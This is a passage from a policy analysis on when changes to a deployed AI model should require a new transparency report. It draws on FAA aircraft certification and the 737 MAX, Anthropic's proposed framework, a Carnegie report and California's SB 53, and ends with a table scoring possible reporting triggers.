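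Two parts of the FAA's test for significance would be useful for AI. The FAA considers a change together with earlier relevant changes to the design, which makes it much harder to avoid a finding of significance by splitting a large change into smaller ones. A change is also automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, which resembles the EU Code's question about the reasons for accepting a model's risks. The FAA makes the decision, although the maker's own staff do much of the technical work on its behalf.

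The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. The FAA approved it in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate that dated from the 1960s. During development, Boeing had given a piece of flight-control software much more power to push the nose down, and key FAA staff didn't know the full extent of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A better definition of "significant" wouldn't have helped much if the people applying it didn't know what had changed. This is an argument for AI companies telling regulators about every change, including those they consider minor.

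Aircraft certification is far too slow to copy for AI models. Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX took about five years, while an AI company may replace a model several times in a year. Engineers can also use physics to predict how a heavier engine will affect an aircraft, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what another month of reinforcement learning will do to a model.

### What Anthropic and the Carnegie report recommend

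Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025) would require a system card when a company deploys a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. This is clearer than "substantially modified" in one respect, since a new tool could count even if the weights stayed the same. It is narrower in other ways. A rise in a model's success rate at hacking from 40 to 64 percent would be substantial, but the company could say that hacking wasn't a new capability. A looser filter probably wouldn't count either. Anthropic doesn't propose a way to measure the change or a person or body to judge it, and the framework has no reporting trigger for models that stay inside the company.

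In the summary of the November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They do not say in the summary when an update should require a new report, though better evaluation would help with any trigger based on capability. OpenAI's requested changes to SB 53 concern monitoring and security, and California's annual review of definitions covers which models and companies the law applies to, so neither is likely to clarify "substantially modified".

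### Combining the options

The best rule would probably combine several of these options. Large developers would publish a company-wide report every three months, with an independent review, that also covers any internal model more capable than the ones they sell. They would also keep a public log of the model versions they serve. Each launch report would contain a plan for later changes, with limits measured from the last reported version. The developer would have to publish a new report before releasing anything outside the plan. A compute threshold would serve as a backstop.

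Most of the added cost would come from testing and independent review, since the log and the plan are short. New York could start with the log, because DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements, but California's Legislature would have to amend SB 53.

The table scores each option on its own. It assumes that developers measure compute and capability from the last reported version, and that the calendar and the log apply only to released models.

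| Trigger | Can outsiders verify it? | Cost | Resistance to splitting | Coverage of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | Poor, unless companies publish audited figures | Low | Good | Fair, if training counts before release |
| Measured change in capability | Fair with outside testers, poor without | High | Good, if the tests are large enough to detect gradual gains | Fair, if the rule requires tests of internal versions |
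| Fixed calendar | Good for whether a report is late, poor for whether it is accurate | Medium | Good | Poor |
| Public log of served versions | Fair, since outsiders can detect some unlogged changes | Low | Good, since every small change appears | Poor |
| Periodic company-wide reports | Fair with an independent reviewer, poor without | Medium to high | Good | Good, if the company can't choose which models to leave out |
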